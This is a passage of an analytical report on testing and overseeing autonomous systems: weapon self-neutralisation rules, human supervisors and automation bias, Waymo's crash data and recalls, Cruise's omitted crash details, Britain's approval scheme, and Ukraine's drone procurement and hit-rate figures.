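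*Self-neutralisation* makes a weapon harmless after a set period. Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1996, requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. A second mechanism must deactivate enough of the rest that no more than 1 in 1,000 of the original mines still work after 120 days. Testers can check whether a mine design meets these limits before anyone uses it in war.

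A machine can also be built to stay inactive when its sensors disagree, as Boeing's redesigned MCAS is. This protects against one bad sensor, but not against two sensors that share a fault and give the same wrong reading. Inaction also has to be safe. An armed drone can abort an attack, but an airliner in mid-air has to keep flying.

### What a monitor cannot check

Engineers can verify a monitor because it is much simpler than the program it supervises. For example, a short program can calculate the distance to a boundary. But a monitor that recognised civilians in a camera image would need the same kind of learned software as the targeting program, and would probably be just as hard to verify.

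Designers can use limits on place and time as a substitute for recognising people. A monitor could block any attack within 300 metres of a listed hospital, outside an area the commander has drawn, or more than 20 minutes after launch. Such rules prevent some mistakes, but they do not protect a family that drives into the permitted area.

A backup that is safe in peacetime may be fatal in combat. A drone that brakes and hovers at a boundary is an easy target, and a fighter that pulls up to avoid a hillside may climb into view of an enemy radar. A pilot can override Auto GCAS, but nobody can override the backup on a drone that is out of radio contact. An enemy who learns what triggers the backup can also trigger it on purpose. False navigation signals might make every drone in a fleet calculate that it had reached its boundary, and all of them would stop at the same time. Soldiers who lose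 drones this way will try to disable the backup.

### Can a person be the safeguard?

When a monitor cannot make a judgement, armies often leave it to a person, who either approves each target or watches the machine and intervenes if needed. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the 1940s. Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour.

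In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task and gave some of them a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid did worse on the monitoring task than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they sometimes followed its advice when reliable instruments contradicted it. Psychologists call this excessive reliance *automation bias*.

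Students have less at stake than soldiers, so their error rates may not carry over to a battlefield. But a National Academies study, cited in the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's statement *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026), found a similar pattern across decades of research, in which people working with automation often understand it poorly, lose track of the situation and let their own skills decline. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had an even harder task, with one minute to overrule a computer that the Army had trained them to trust.

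Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, argued in Military Times that a person who only approves what a machine proposes is "a design failure" and gives no real protection. His example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine introduced in 1982. It stopped so often with unexplained error messages that operators got used to pressing a key to continue. Software faults caused six overdoses, three of them fatal, and one operator restarted the machine several times without knowing that each restart delivered another overdose. The operators had no good way to tell a dangerous error from a trivial one, so the case is better evidence against uninformed approval than against supervision in general.

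If a targeting program proposes 1,000 targets and 999 are correct, an operator who approves everything will be right 99.9% of the time and will seldom see an error to learn from. If the operator catches half the errors, the rate of mistaken strikes falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. That reduction is worth having, but it is much less protection than people tend to imagine when they hear that a human makes the final decision. A heavy workload weakens this protection further. An operator with ten drones that each propose one target a minute has six seconds for each decision.

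The case for human supervision is that people can do much more than approve a machine's decisions. HFES wants machines to show supervisors what the machines are doing, how well they are performing and what they will do next, and it wants testers to check whether people can notice and correct the machines' errors. The X-62A's safety pilots were experts watching one aircraft from inside it. They could take over at once, and automatic trips protected them if they were slow. A tired soldier watching several drones on a screen has few of these advantages. In its guidebook, the Pentagon concedes that its measures of how well people and autonomous systems work together are not yet mature.

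Testers could start by measuring how many errors supervisors catch. Airport security services add fake images of weapons to X-ray scans to keep screeners alert and see what they miss. An army could do the same in exercises by mixing known mistakes into the proposed targets. If operators stopped 60 out of 100 planted mistakes, commanders would know roughly how much protection the operators' approval provides, and operators would have a reason to keep looking.

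## Fleet data: driverless cars on public roads

By the end of June 2026, taxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The fleet provides the largest public record of an autonomous system that a company released and then kept correcting. The cars crash much less often than human drivers on the same streets. But they have also driven past stopped school buses, into floodwater and through lanes that road crews had closed, and some of Waymo's fixes for these errors did not last.

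### Who approves a driverless car

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and manufacturers certify that their own cars meet them. No federal standard covers how driving software should behave, and companies do not need federal approval before using it on public roads. The form for reporting a recall has a space for the standard that the product broke, which Waymo left empty when it recalled its software over school buses.

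NHTSA mostly acts after cars are released. It opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after the car's launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). A 2021 order requires companies to report their driverless cars' crashes, including many that a human driver would not report to the police. If a safety defect emerges, the company must recall the cars. In an ordinary recall, the company writes to thousands of owners and waits for them to visit a garage, but Waymo owns its fleet and can update every car itself.

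The order does not require companies to report how far their cars drive, so outsiders can calculate crash rates only for companies that publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. This method covers every company that files reports, but it cannot show how often any company's cars crash.

States decide where the cars may operate. According to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits and approves the area, and the Public Utilities Commission must also agree before a company carries passengers somewhere new. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the DMV adopted new rules that let it restrict part of a company's operations and let police cite the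 company when its cars break traffic laws.

Waymo has expanded gradually under these permits. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and spread from San Francisco in stages from August 2024. It began freeway rides in November 2025 (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). A year later it was operating in 15 metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

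### How often Waymo's cars crash

Waymo's own researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), published what appears to be the newest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covers 56.7 million driverless miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the main results were 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections.

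Waymo has since applied the same method to nearly five times as many miles and published the results on its website:

| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
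| Injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |

The counts follow from the reductions that Waymo reports. The intervals account for chance in Waymo's crash count but not for error in the human crash rate, which is also an estimate. The researchers estimated that rate from police crash reports and mileage records for passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. For injury crashes, they raised the human rate to account for the estimated 32% that go unreported. Without that adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be 74% below the human one. The researchers could not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

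The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Waymo's injury-crash rate is similar in all five of its main areas, between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles, while the rate for human drivers ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo therefore reports its largest reduction, 90%, in San Francisco. But its overall rate is still 66% lower than the human rate in Phoenix.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, did its own study. According to CBT News, its researchers excluded crashes with a human safety operator in the car, then judged which of the rest a human driver would have had to report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a 68% reduction in these crashes across four cities. Streetsblog (2026) adds that there were 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. But in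 San Francisco, police-reportable crashes fell short of that, with a reduction of only 35%, the smallest among the three cities for which Streetsblog gives figures. Streetsblog suggests that inconsistent police reporting may be the reason, which would also make Waymo's 90% figure for the city less certain.

Waymo's website quotes the chief research officer of IIHS under the heading of research partners, so IIHS is not a complete outsider. It still criticised the federal data as too poor for continuous monitoring as fleets grow.

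Waymo's cars also had fewer insurance claims than human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, which covered 25.3 million Waymo miles and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Compared only with people driving recent cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of other people's cars explains little of the difference. Liability claims are useful because they depend partly on who was to blame, whereas Waymo's crash counts include all crashes regardless of fault. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were rear-end collisions, and many of those were probably other drivers hitting a Waymo, since IIHS found that Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did.

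None of these studies shows whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths. Its mileage is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed if no one died, but a single death would raise their figure to about 435 million. Their calculation also uses the death rate for all American roads, including the freeways and country roads that Waymo's figures leave out.

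The crash figures also combine many versions of the software. Waymo's fleet drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or nearly 4 million a week. By the formula given earlier, a new version needs about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that it has such crashes no more often than human drivers do. Waymo could collect that evidence in about four weeks if it did not change the software during that time. This speed is an advantage of a large fleet, but thousands of cars would be using the new version while the evidence came in.

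### School buses

Crash rates also miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, and stay stopped, because children may be crossing the road.

In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. The cars still stopped or slowed for school buses, but some then calculated that they were blocking the bus or another vehicle with priority, and drove on to get out of its way. The function that made them clear the way was older and had not caused this before. Waymo gave this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which also sets out how it responded:

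- On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring recorded what engineers later recognised as the first known case.
- In October, the engineers noticed that such cases were becoming more frequent and found the cause.
- Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 cars.
- On 2 December, it decided to call the update a recall.

Waymo found and fixed the fault within eight weeks of the first known case, and no car hit anyone. This would have been excellent evidence for learning from use if not for what happened later.

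Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that by late January 2026, cameras on Austin's school buses had recorded 23 violations by Waymos, some of them after the recall. The school district asked Waymo to stop operating while its buses were picking up and dropping off children. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, some of which may predate the August software.

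At least one violation had a different cause, the failure of a human safeguard. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a bus that was loading children and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board, notes that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

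In November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had updated every car.

In response to earlier criticism, Waymo said that its cars safely encounter thousands of school buses a week, and that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year. Waymo may well be right that its cars do better than people, but the raw counts are not enough to establish this because people drive far more miles in Austin than Waymo's cars do.

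A test could probably have found the August fault. The law is clear, and engineers can park a bus on a track, switch on its lights and check whether the car stays stopped. They would have needed to repeat the test after every update, with other vehicles around, because the fault came from a new prediction method acting on an old function. Testing the car alone would not have revealed the January mistake, so Waymo would also have had to test its remote workers, perhaps by planting questions with known answers.

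### Floods and closed freeway lanes

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio detected a flooded lane, slowed down and drove in anyway. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps the same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, and later recalled 3,791 cars. But in May it suspended service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, so the first restrictions had apparently not been enough.

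Closed freeway lanes were harder for Waymo's cars. Before freeway rides began, Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director at Waymo, told reporters that construction and police activity could be different on freeways. The cars later had trouble with both. They drove into closed construction zones at least 13 times, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco area, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026). Waymo stopped freeway rides in May, recalled 3,871 cars in June and returned to freeways in July with new software.

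On 5 November three Waymos entered a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV banned driverless Waymos from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" and saying that the incidents had happened despite the corrections made after May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in other states too. At the end of the month it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because vehicles had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

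Waymo said the US 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions. Its published crash figures exclude freeways, so nobody could have used them to detect the problem or check whether the July repair had worked.

A company can easily close a lane on a test track, and Waymo probably tried many closures, at least in simulation. But road crews arrange cones, signs and lorries in many different ways, so software that handles the 13 known cases can still fail on a new one. Waymo needed to test the July software on closures that its engineers had not used to develop it, ideally ones that somebody else had designed.

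### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over. This dragged her about 20 feet, according to *Waymo Spotlights Safety Record*.

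Cruise's report to NHTSA left out the dragging. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November, about five weeks after the collision, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change what they did after a crash. A year later the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence the investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

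Almost no amount of ordinary driving would have exposed this fault before it hurt someone. An engineer listing possible accidents could have asked what the car should do after hitting a person, and tested the answer with a dummy under the car. The repair was quick once Cruise worked on it. But regulators, courts and insurers need to know what happened, and Cruise had the most complete record of the collision.

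Waymo's cars dominate the fleet statistics because the company publishes its mileage and, unlike Cruise, has stayed in business. A buyer therefore can't assume from these statistics that other driverless cars are as safe as Waymo's.

### The power cut

In December 2025 a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* notes that Waymo's cars stopped in traffic and caused gridlock. Waymo said its cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and had passed more than 7,000 of them that day. But some cars sent requests to remote workers to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came too slowly. The company suspended its service, resumed it the next day and promised to give the cars better information about power cuts.

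This was a common-mode failure: many cars got stuck at once for the same reason, even though each behaved cautiously. Neither testing one car at one dark traffic light nor driving millions of miles with the power on would have revealed it. Waymo could have found it with little effort by simulating several hundred cars that all needed help at the same moment and measuring how long the replies took. Armies that plan to have a few operators supervise many drones could run the same test, since jamming or bad weather might make all the drones request help at once.

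### Britain's approval before use

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a vehicle as self-driving before anyone can use it that way, and the company behind the vehicle, rather than its user, is responsible for most driving offences, according to the law firm SHMA. The Act aims for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

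| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 20 May 2024 | The Act becomes law |
| 15 May 2026 | Rules on permits for automated passenger services take effect |
| 9 September 2026 | Consultation on ten draft safety principles closes |
| 7 January 2027 | Limits on how companies may market automated vehicles take effect |
| Second half of 2027 | The government expects the full authorisation scheme to begin |

The law firm CMS gives the dates for the consultation and the full scheme. Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* gives the date for the permits, and Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* gives the date for marketing. The permits are meant to allow small taxi and bus services without safety drivers before the full scheme exists. Burges Salmon, another law firm, reported that the government wanted these pilots to start in spring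 2026. Britain will therefore also learn from use, but on a smaller scale and under permits.

The British standard is stricter than the one in Waymo's crash figures, which compare its cars with human drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones, so a car could be safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one. Waymo compares its cars with an attentive driver in some of its models. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, leaving her with minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from 17 miles an hour to less than 6, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at 14 miles an hour. That comparison is close to the British standard, but it comes from the company's own model of a single collision.

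Independent tests can at least reject an unsafe system, which takes far fewer miles than proving that a good one is safe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program, in simulation and on the University of Michigan's test track. The program showed 6 of the 14 skills they were looking for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average driver. They also found dangerous situations that nobody had known about. Autoware is not a commercial taxi service, and passing such tests would not prove that a car was as safe as a Waymo.

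Authorisation would not necessarily have prevented Waymo's problem with school buses, which began with an update to a service that had been running for years. To catch a similar problem, British regulators would have to review important updates or make companies repeat the relevant tests. If the cars are as safe as Waymo's figures suggest, waiting also means that people keep having crashes that the cars would have avoided.

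### Why weapons are different

Sales and customer complaints did little to correct the problems in these cases. Waymo's own monitoring found the first school-bus case, but a school district, the DMV and federal investigators kept pressing the company when the problem recurred after its repairs. Passengers continued to take more than half a million trips a week. The theory of externalised costs predicts this, since a passenger who gets home on time has little reason to complain about a danger to road workers or to children getting off a bus.

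Public authorities could act because they had good evidence. Bus cameras and passers-by film the cars, and injured people can hire lawyers. In 2025, for example, a woman hurt in a bicycle crash with a Waymo in San Francisco sued the company. If an army keeps the recording of a drone strike secret, the result could be like the Cruise case, except that no other agency could tell the regulator.

Waymo was also able to take its taxis off freeways across the country within days. It lost some fares and journeys took longer, but the taxis kept running on ordinary streets. An army in battle may be unable to ground its drones. An enemy also tries to fool the machine, whereas road crews put out cones to help drivers see a closed lane.

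An autonomous controller in a power plant has more in common with driverless cars than an autonomous weapon does. Its owner faces courts, insurers and a regulator, and customers notice power cuts. But few plants are alike enough to produce comparable data on the scale of the cars' 4 million miles a week, and a plant's controller often has no equivalent of pulling over.

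## Battlefield experience: Ukraine as a testing ground

Ukrainian soldiers use so many drones that common faults show up within days, and the government has built a system that turns what they learn into new orders. *Partnering with Ukraine* (Jacoby, 2026) reports that Ukraine made a few thousand drones in 2022 and about four million in 2025. The country had five or six private weapons makers before the invasion and now has more than 1,000. A growing number of its small attack drones can follow a target on their own at the end of the flight.

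### Points for hits

Brave1, a government-backed accelerator, connects weapons makers with soldiers and test ranges. Its online shop, Brave1 Market, sells drones, ground robots and jammers to combat units, which can pay with money or with *ePoints* earned in battle. A unit gets 12 points for an enemy casualty, 20 for immobilising a tank and 40 for destroying one, according to Petrov's *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement*. It can also earn points for reconnaissance, evacuating the wounded and sending a robot instead of a person on a supply run. Every kill needs video evidence, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. Drone pilots already have this footage.

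The current version of the scheme began on 1 August 2025. In its first year, more than 400 units spent points on equipment worth $1 billion and received about 500,000 systems, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Troops have placed $1 billion in orders in the first year*. Items in stock arrive in seven days on average. Digital State UA's *Ukraine’s Brave1 Market* reports that the first brigade to order waited six days.

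Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said the government started the scheme to get verified battlefield data, according to hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage*. The website of the President of Ukraine reports nearly 820,000 recorded drone strikes in 2025. About 95% of drone units have joined the scheme, according to Censor.NET's *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* (2026). The ministry studies the highest-scoring units for good ideas and looks for ways to improve the lowest-scoring ones.

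Ukraine offers near-ideal conditions for market-driven testing. The soldiers who choose a drone are usually the ones in danger if it fails, they buy again within weeks, and they have more than 1,100 products to choose from. The United States has recently copied the marketplace, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine turned combat into currency*. But an army at peace has to get its results from exercises instead of combat.

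### From delivery to redesign

Most drones reach a Ukrainian unit incomplete, without explosives or the relay that extends their range. Nearly every unit has a small technical team that finishes them, modifies them with 3D-printed parts and sends new specifications to the maker, who builds the changes into the next version. Jacoby counts four or five such cycles a year. Oleksii Vyskub, the first deputy defence minister, told Business Insider that Ukrainian drones often change every three months. UNIAN's *Западные компании выстраиваются в очередь ради испытаний своего оружия в Украине*, which summarises the interview, reports that he could think of only one Western company that kept up.

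The Estonian company KrattWorks found its reconnaissance drone obsolete within three months, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*. Its redesigned drone can switch among six radio bands, and it compares satellite navigation with its own sensors to detect false signals. Some false signals indicate that a drone is much too high, causing it to fly into the ground.

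Anduril, an American weapons company, took longer to change its drone. Early in the war it sent Ukraine about 40 Ghosts, which look like miniature helicopters, according to a source in Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. The drones had trouble with Russian jamming, and the source said the company had misunderstood how terrain and jammed satellite navigation could disrupt a flight plan. Anduril delivered a changed version, the Ghost X, in December 2023. If the first Ghosts arrived in the summer of 2022, Ukrainian makers had time for about six cycles before the Ghost X arrived.

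A company spokeswoman told Reuters that the Ghost X proved Anduril had learned its lessons. That may be true, but the Reuters report gives no loss rate for either version, and Ukraine treats such figures as state secrets. Soldiers also found faults in the new drone in peacetime. A Ghost X crashed near troops during a US Army exercise in Germany in January 2025 because of a rotor problem that Anduril says it has fixed. Army units also wanted better power management in extreme cold.

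### "Test in Ukraine"

Foreign companies can join the feedback system through "Test in Ukraine", which Brave1 announced in July 2025. Arab News' *Ukraine offers its front line as test bed for foreign weapons* (2025) describes how a company sends its product, trains the soldiers online and waits for their reports. The company can also run the trial itself. By mid-August, 45 companies had applied, according to DSEI Gateway News' *‘Test in Ukraine’ initiative attracts 45 international companies* (2025).

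Despite the name, only some of the trials take place at the front. Sullivan's criticism that Ukrainians bear the risk for foreign firms is based on the idea that untried weapons go straight into battle. But the first company to take part, the German manufacturer Diehl, tried its ground robot on a brigade's training ground, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Becomes Real-Time Lab for Global Military Innovation*. Soldiers who had used such robots in combat told the engineers what to change, so Diehl got much of the benefit of battlefield experience without anyone having to depend on its robot under fire.

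Occam Industries, a British start-up, learned that its AI software worked but that the hardware carrying it was unsuitable for the front. UNIAN reports that the software now runs on Ukrainian drones. *NATO Commander Urges More Arms Makers To Test Their Weapons in Ukraine* quotes General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's top commander in Europe, as saying that some other firms "decided to go home because they can’t compete in that environment".

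### What jamming exposed

The strongest argument for testing in combat is that many Western weapons performed poorly in Ukraine after their makers had declared them ready. Political Wire's *Russia Jamming U.S. Weapons in Ukraine* (2024) cites a May 2024 Washington Post report that many American satellite-guided munitions could not withstand Russian jamming and that Kyiv had stopped using some types. The same year, Ukraine's security service gave up Anduril's Altius attack drones because they lost contact and missed their targets, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*. SOFX's *US drones underperform in Ukraine* reports that the chief executive of Skydio, another American maker, admitted that the company's drones had failed on the front lines.

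Anduril says Altius drones have destroyed many valuable targets. It also accepts that the Altius and the Ghost struggled under jamming, and says many drones had effective hit rates of only 10% to 15%, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*.

Ukraine built its own drones rather than wait for Western makers to improve theirs. Fedorov said in November 2024 that 96% of the million drones sent to the front that year were Ukrainian-made. Cost and supply explain only part of that share. An army at peace might have kept the foreign drones in storage for years without discovering the problem with them.

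It is less clear whether it took a war to find these faults. Western engineers probably could not have predicted every form of Russian jamming in 2022, and the jamming has changed since. But once soldiers knew what it was like, testers could reproduce much of it. In June 2024 the American company Shield AI flew its V-BAT reconnaissance drone within 1,000 metres of jammers without trouble, in a test that other drones had failed. GovExec (2024) reports that sceptical NATO and American officials insisted on a further trial against the enemy, and that a Ukrainian operator supported the company's account of its success. The earlier test had therefore correctly shown that the V-BAT could withstand jamming before any unit relied on it.

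### How often machine-guided drones hit

The best public figures concern the HX-2, an attack drone from the German company Helsing with a claimed range of up to 100 kilometres. Helsing drew on Ukraine's experience with the company's earlier HF-1 drone, according to Euromaidan Press' *NATO allies test German AI drone as Ukraine already destroys Russian equipment* (2025). But the HX-2 has a different airframe, and the HF-1's use in combat could not show how the HX-2 would behave.

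Militarnyi's *WELT* reports that a Ukrainian document sent to the German defence ministry recorded five hits in 14 front-line uses. The video link was unstable. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* explains that the camera was fixed and had no zoom, so operators lost drones by flying dangerously close to identify targets. Bloomberg's sources separately said that only a quarter of the drones in one front-line test launched, because of catapult problems. Helsing denies that launches failed at a high rate.

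Other figures for Helsing's drones are much better, though several come from people with an interest in the result:

| Setting | Result | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian front, HX-2 | 5 hits in 14 uses (36%) | Ukrainian document reported by WELT |
| Ukrainian front, one unit, model unclear | About 40% hits or near-hits | WELT's report on the unit |
| Ukrainian front, HX-2, 59th Brigade | About 80% | The soldiers, to state-owned UNITED24 |
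| Tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya, HX-2 | Close to 100% | Helsing |
| German military tests, HX-2 | More than 90% | The head of the German armed forces |
| Exercise in Lithuania, 2026, HX-2 | 15 hits in 17 (88%) | Army Recognition's account of the exercise |

The second row comes from a WELT article quoted by IMI, a German group critical of military spending. The soldiers' estimate comes from draftidf.co.il's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine*. Helsing (2026) published its own figure in reply to Bloomberg. The German figure is from Kohanets and Frolova's *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*, and Army Recognition's *U.S. soldiers test Helsing HX-2 AI strike drone achieving 15 kills* is the source for Lithuania.

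These samples are small. Five hits in 14 is consistent with a true hit rate anywhere from 13% to 65%, and 15 in 17 with one from 64% to 99%. The Kenyan trial involved only 15 launches (Molinelli, 2025, *The British Army tests the Helsing HX-2 in Kenya*). Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the results of the 14 front-line uses and the results in Lithuania.

The enemy is one obvious explanation, but the drones also differed. The Defense Post's *Ukraine, Germany Pause Further Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Technical Issues* reports that some of those tested in Ukraine lacked the AI components for navigating in mid-flight, finding a target by sight and homing in on it. The 36% figure may therefore reflect how the HX-2 performs without much of its autonomy. German officials and company representatives also said the data came from an earlier configuration. The Lithuanian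 result may reflect real repairs, an easier task or both.

Accounts differ on whether the soldiers wanted more HX-2 drones after the tests. Bloomberg reported that Ukraine had paused further orders (Kutielieva and Balachuk, 2026, *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems*). Helsing replied that the unit that tested the HX-2 had asked for more than 1,000 additional drones. Both accounts could be true if they refer to different officials. A unit might also reasonably want a drone that hits its target a third of the time if it can reach a supply depot that nothing else can.

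The ministry reported in September 2026 that the overall number of successful AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since the start of the year. It did not say how many strikes or attempts there were, so the increase shows wider use but not better accuracy.

None of these figures separates a harmless miss from an attack on the wrong vehicle or person.

### Checks before purchase

Ukraine still tests new weapons before using them in combat. Ukrinform's *Ukraine conducts large-scale testing of ground robotic platforms* reports that after 50 teams tried out their ground robots, Fedorov called the training ground "a crucial stage before deployment to the front". New attack drones have flown up to 25 kilometres on test ranges under several kinds of jamming, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Brave1 tests a new type of FPV drones in field trials*. Makers whose products pass can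 get contracts quickly, but about 80% of resources go to products that have already worked in combat, according to korabelov.info's *Next-generation Ukrainian FPV drones strike targets at 25 km despite electronic warfare*.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes a test of machine-guided drones that set the clearest published standard. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, find a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Teams had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven companies passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

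If a drone hits with probability *q* on each attempt, its chance of passing the test is 3*q*² − 2*q*³. A drone that hits 80% of the time would pass 90% of the time, one that hits half the time would pass 50% of the time, and one with the HX-2's front-line hit rate of 36% would still pass almost 30% of the time. The test was therefore weak evidence about any one drone. The group as a whole was probably good, because if all seven had hit only half the time, there would have been only a 6% chance of six or more passing.

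The ministry's description, like the published criteria for Gauntlet I, doesn't mention any objects the drone was supposed to leave alone. The ministry stresses that a person still decides to carry out each strike, but that decision helps only if the drone then stays locked on to the vehicle the person chose. Testers could check this by driving a second vehicle past the chosen one.

Products normally enter service through *codification*, which puts them on the armed forces' official list. The government has simplified this procedure, and according to Ukrinform's *Brave1 Market, a marketplace of the latest technologies for the Ukrainian military*, units spending their own money can also buy non-codified products. Soldiers also alter drones after delivery, so the version they fly may differ from the one that was codified.

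Front-line testing was part of Ukraine's approval process for Helsing's HX-2 drone. Fiorenza reports in *Ukraine conflict* that in July 2025 a Helsing executive expected Ukraine to finish qualifying the drone within weeks. By January 2026, Helsing said that Ukraine had approved it after front-line tests and that the company was delivering several hundred a month.

A small trial like this is a sensible form of staged release, but a fault that sends the drone after the wrong vehicle once in 100 flights would have an 87% chance of not appearing in 14 uses.

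### What the videos leave out

The soldiers using a weapon are the first to suffer if it doesn't work. A crew struggling with a broken catapult is exposed for longer, and drone crews are valuable targets. In August 2025, Ukraine's points system awarded 25 points for killing a Russian drone pilot and only eight for destroying a tank. Civilians can also be hurt, but they don't choose the drone or earn points.

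Changing the number of points awarded for each type of target lets commanders steer units towards the targets that matter most, but it also distorts the data. If strikes on tanks increase after the reward rises from eight to 40 points, analysts cannot tell whether drones have become better at destroying tanks or pilots have started looking for tanks.

The scheme also records hits but not attempts. A unit that uses 100 drones to make ten hits scores more than a unit that uses 20 to make nine, if their targets are worth the same. Outsiders can't work out a hit rate by dividing 820,000 recorded strikes by four million drones made, because many drones observe or carry supplies, some fly many times and others are still in storage. Jacoby estimates that the enemy intercepts 40% to 60% of small attack drones, and a record of hits leaves out those losses.

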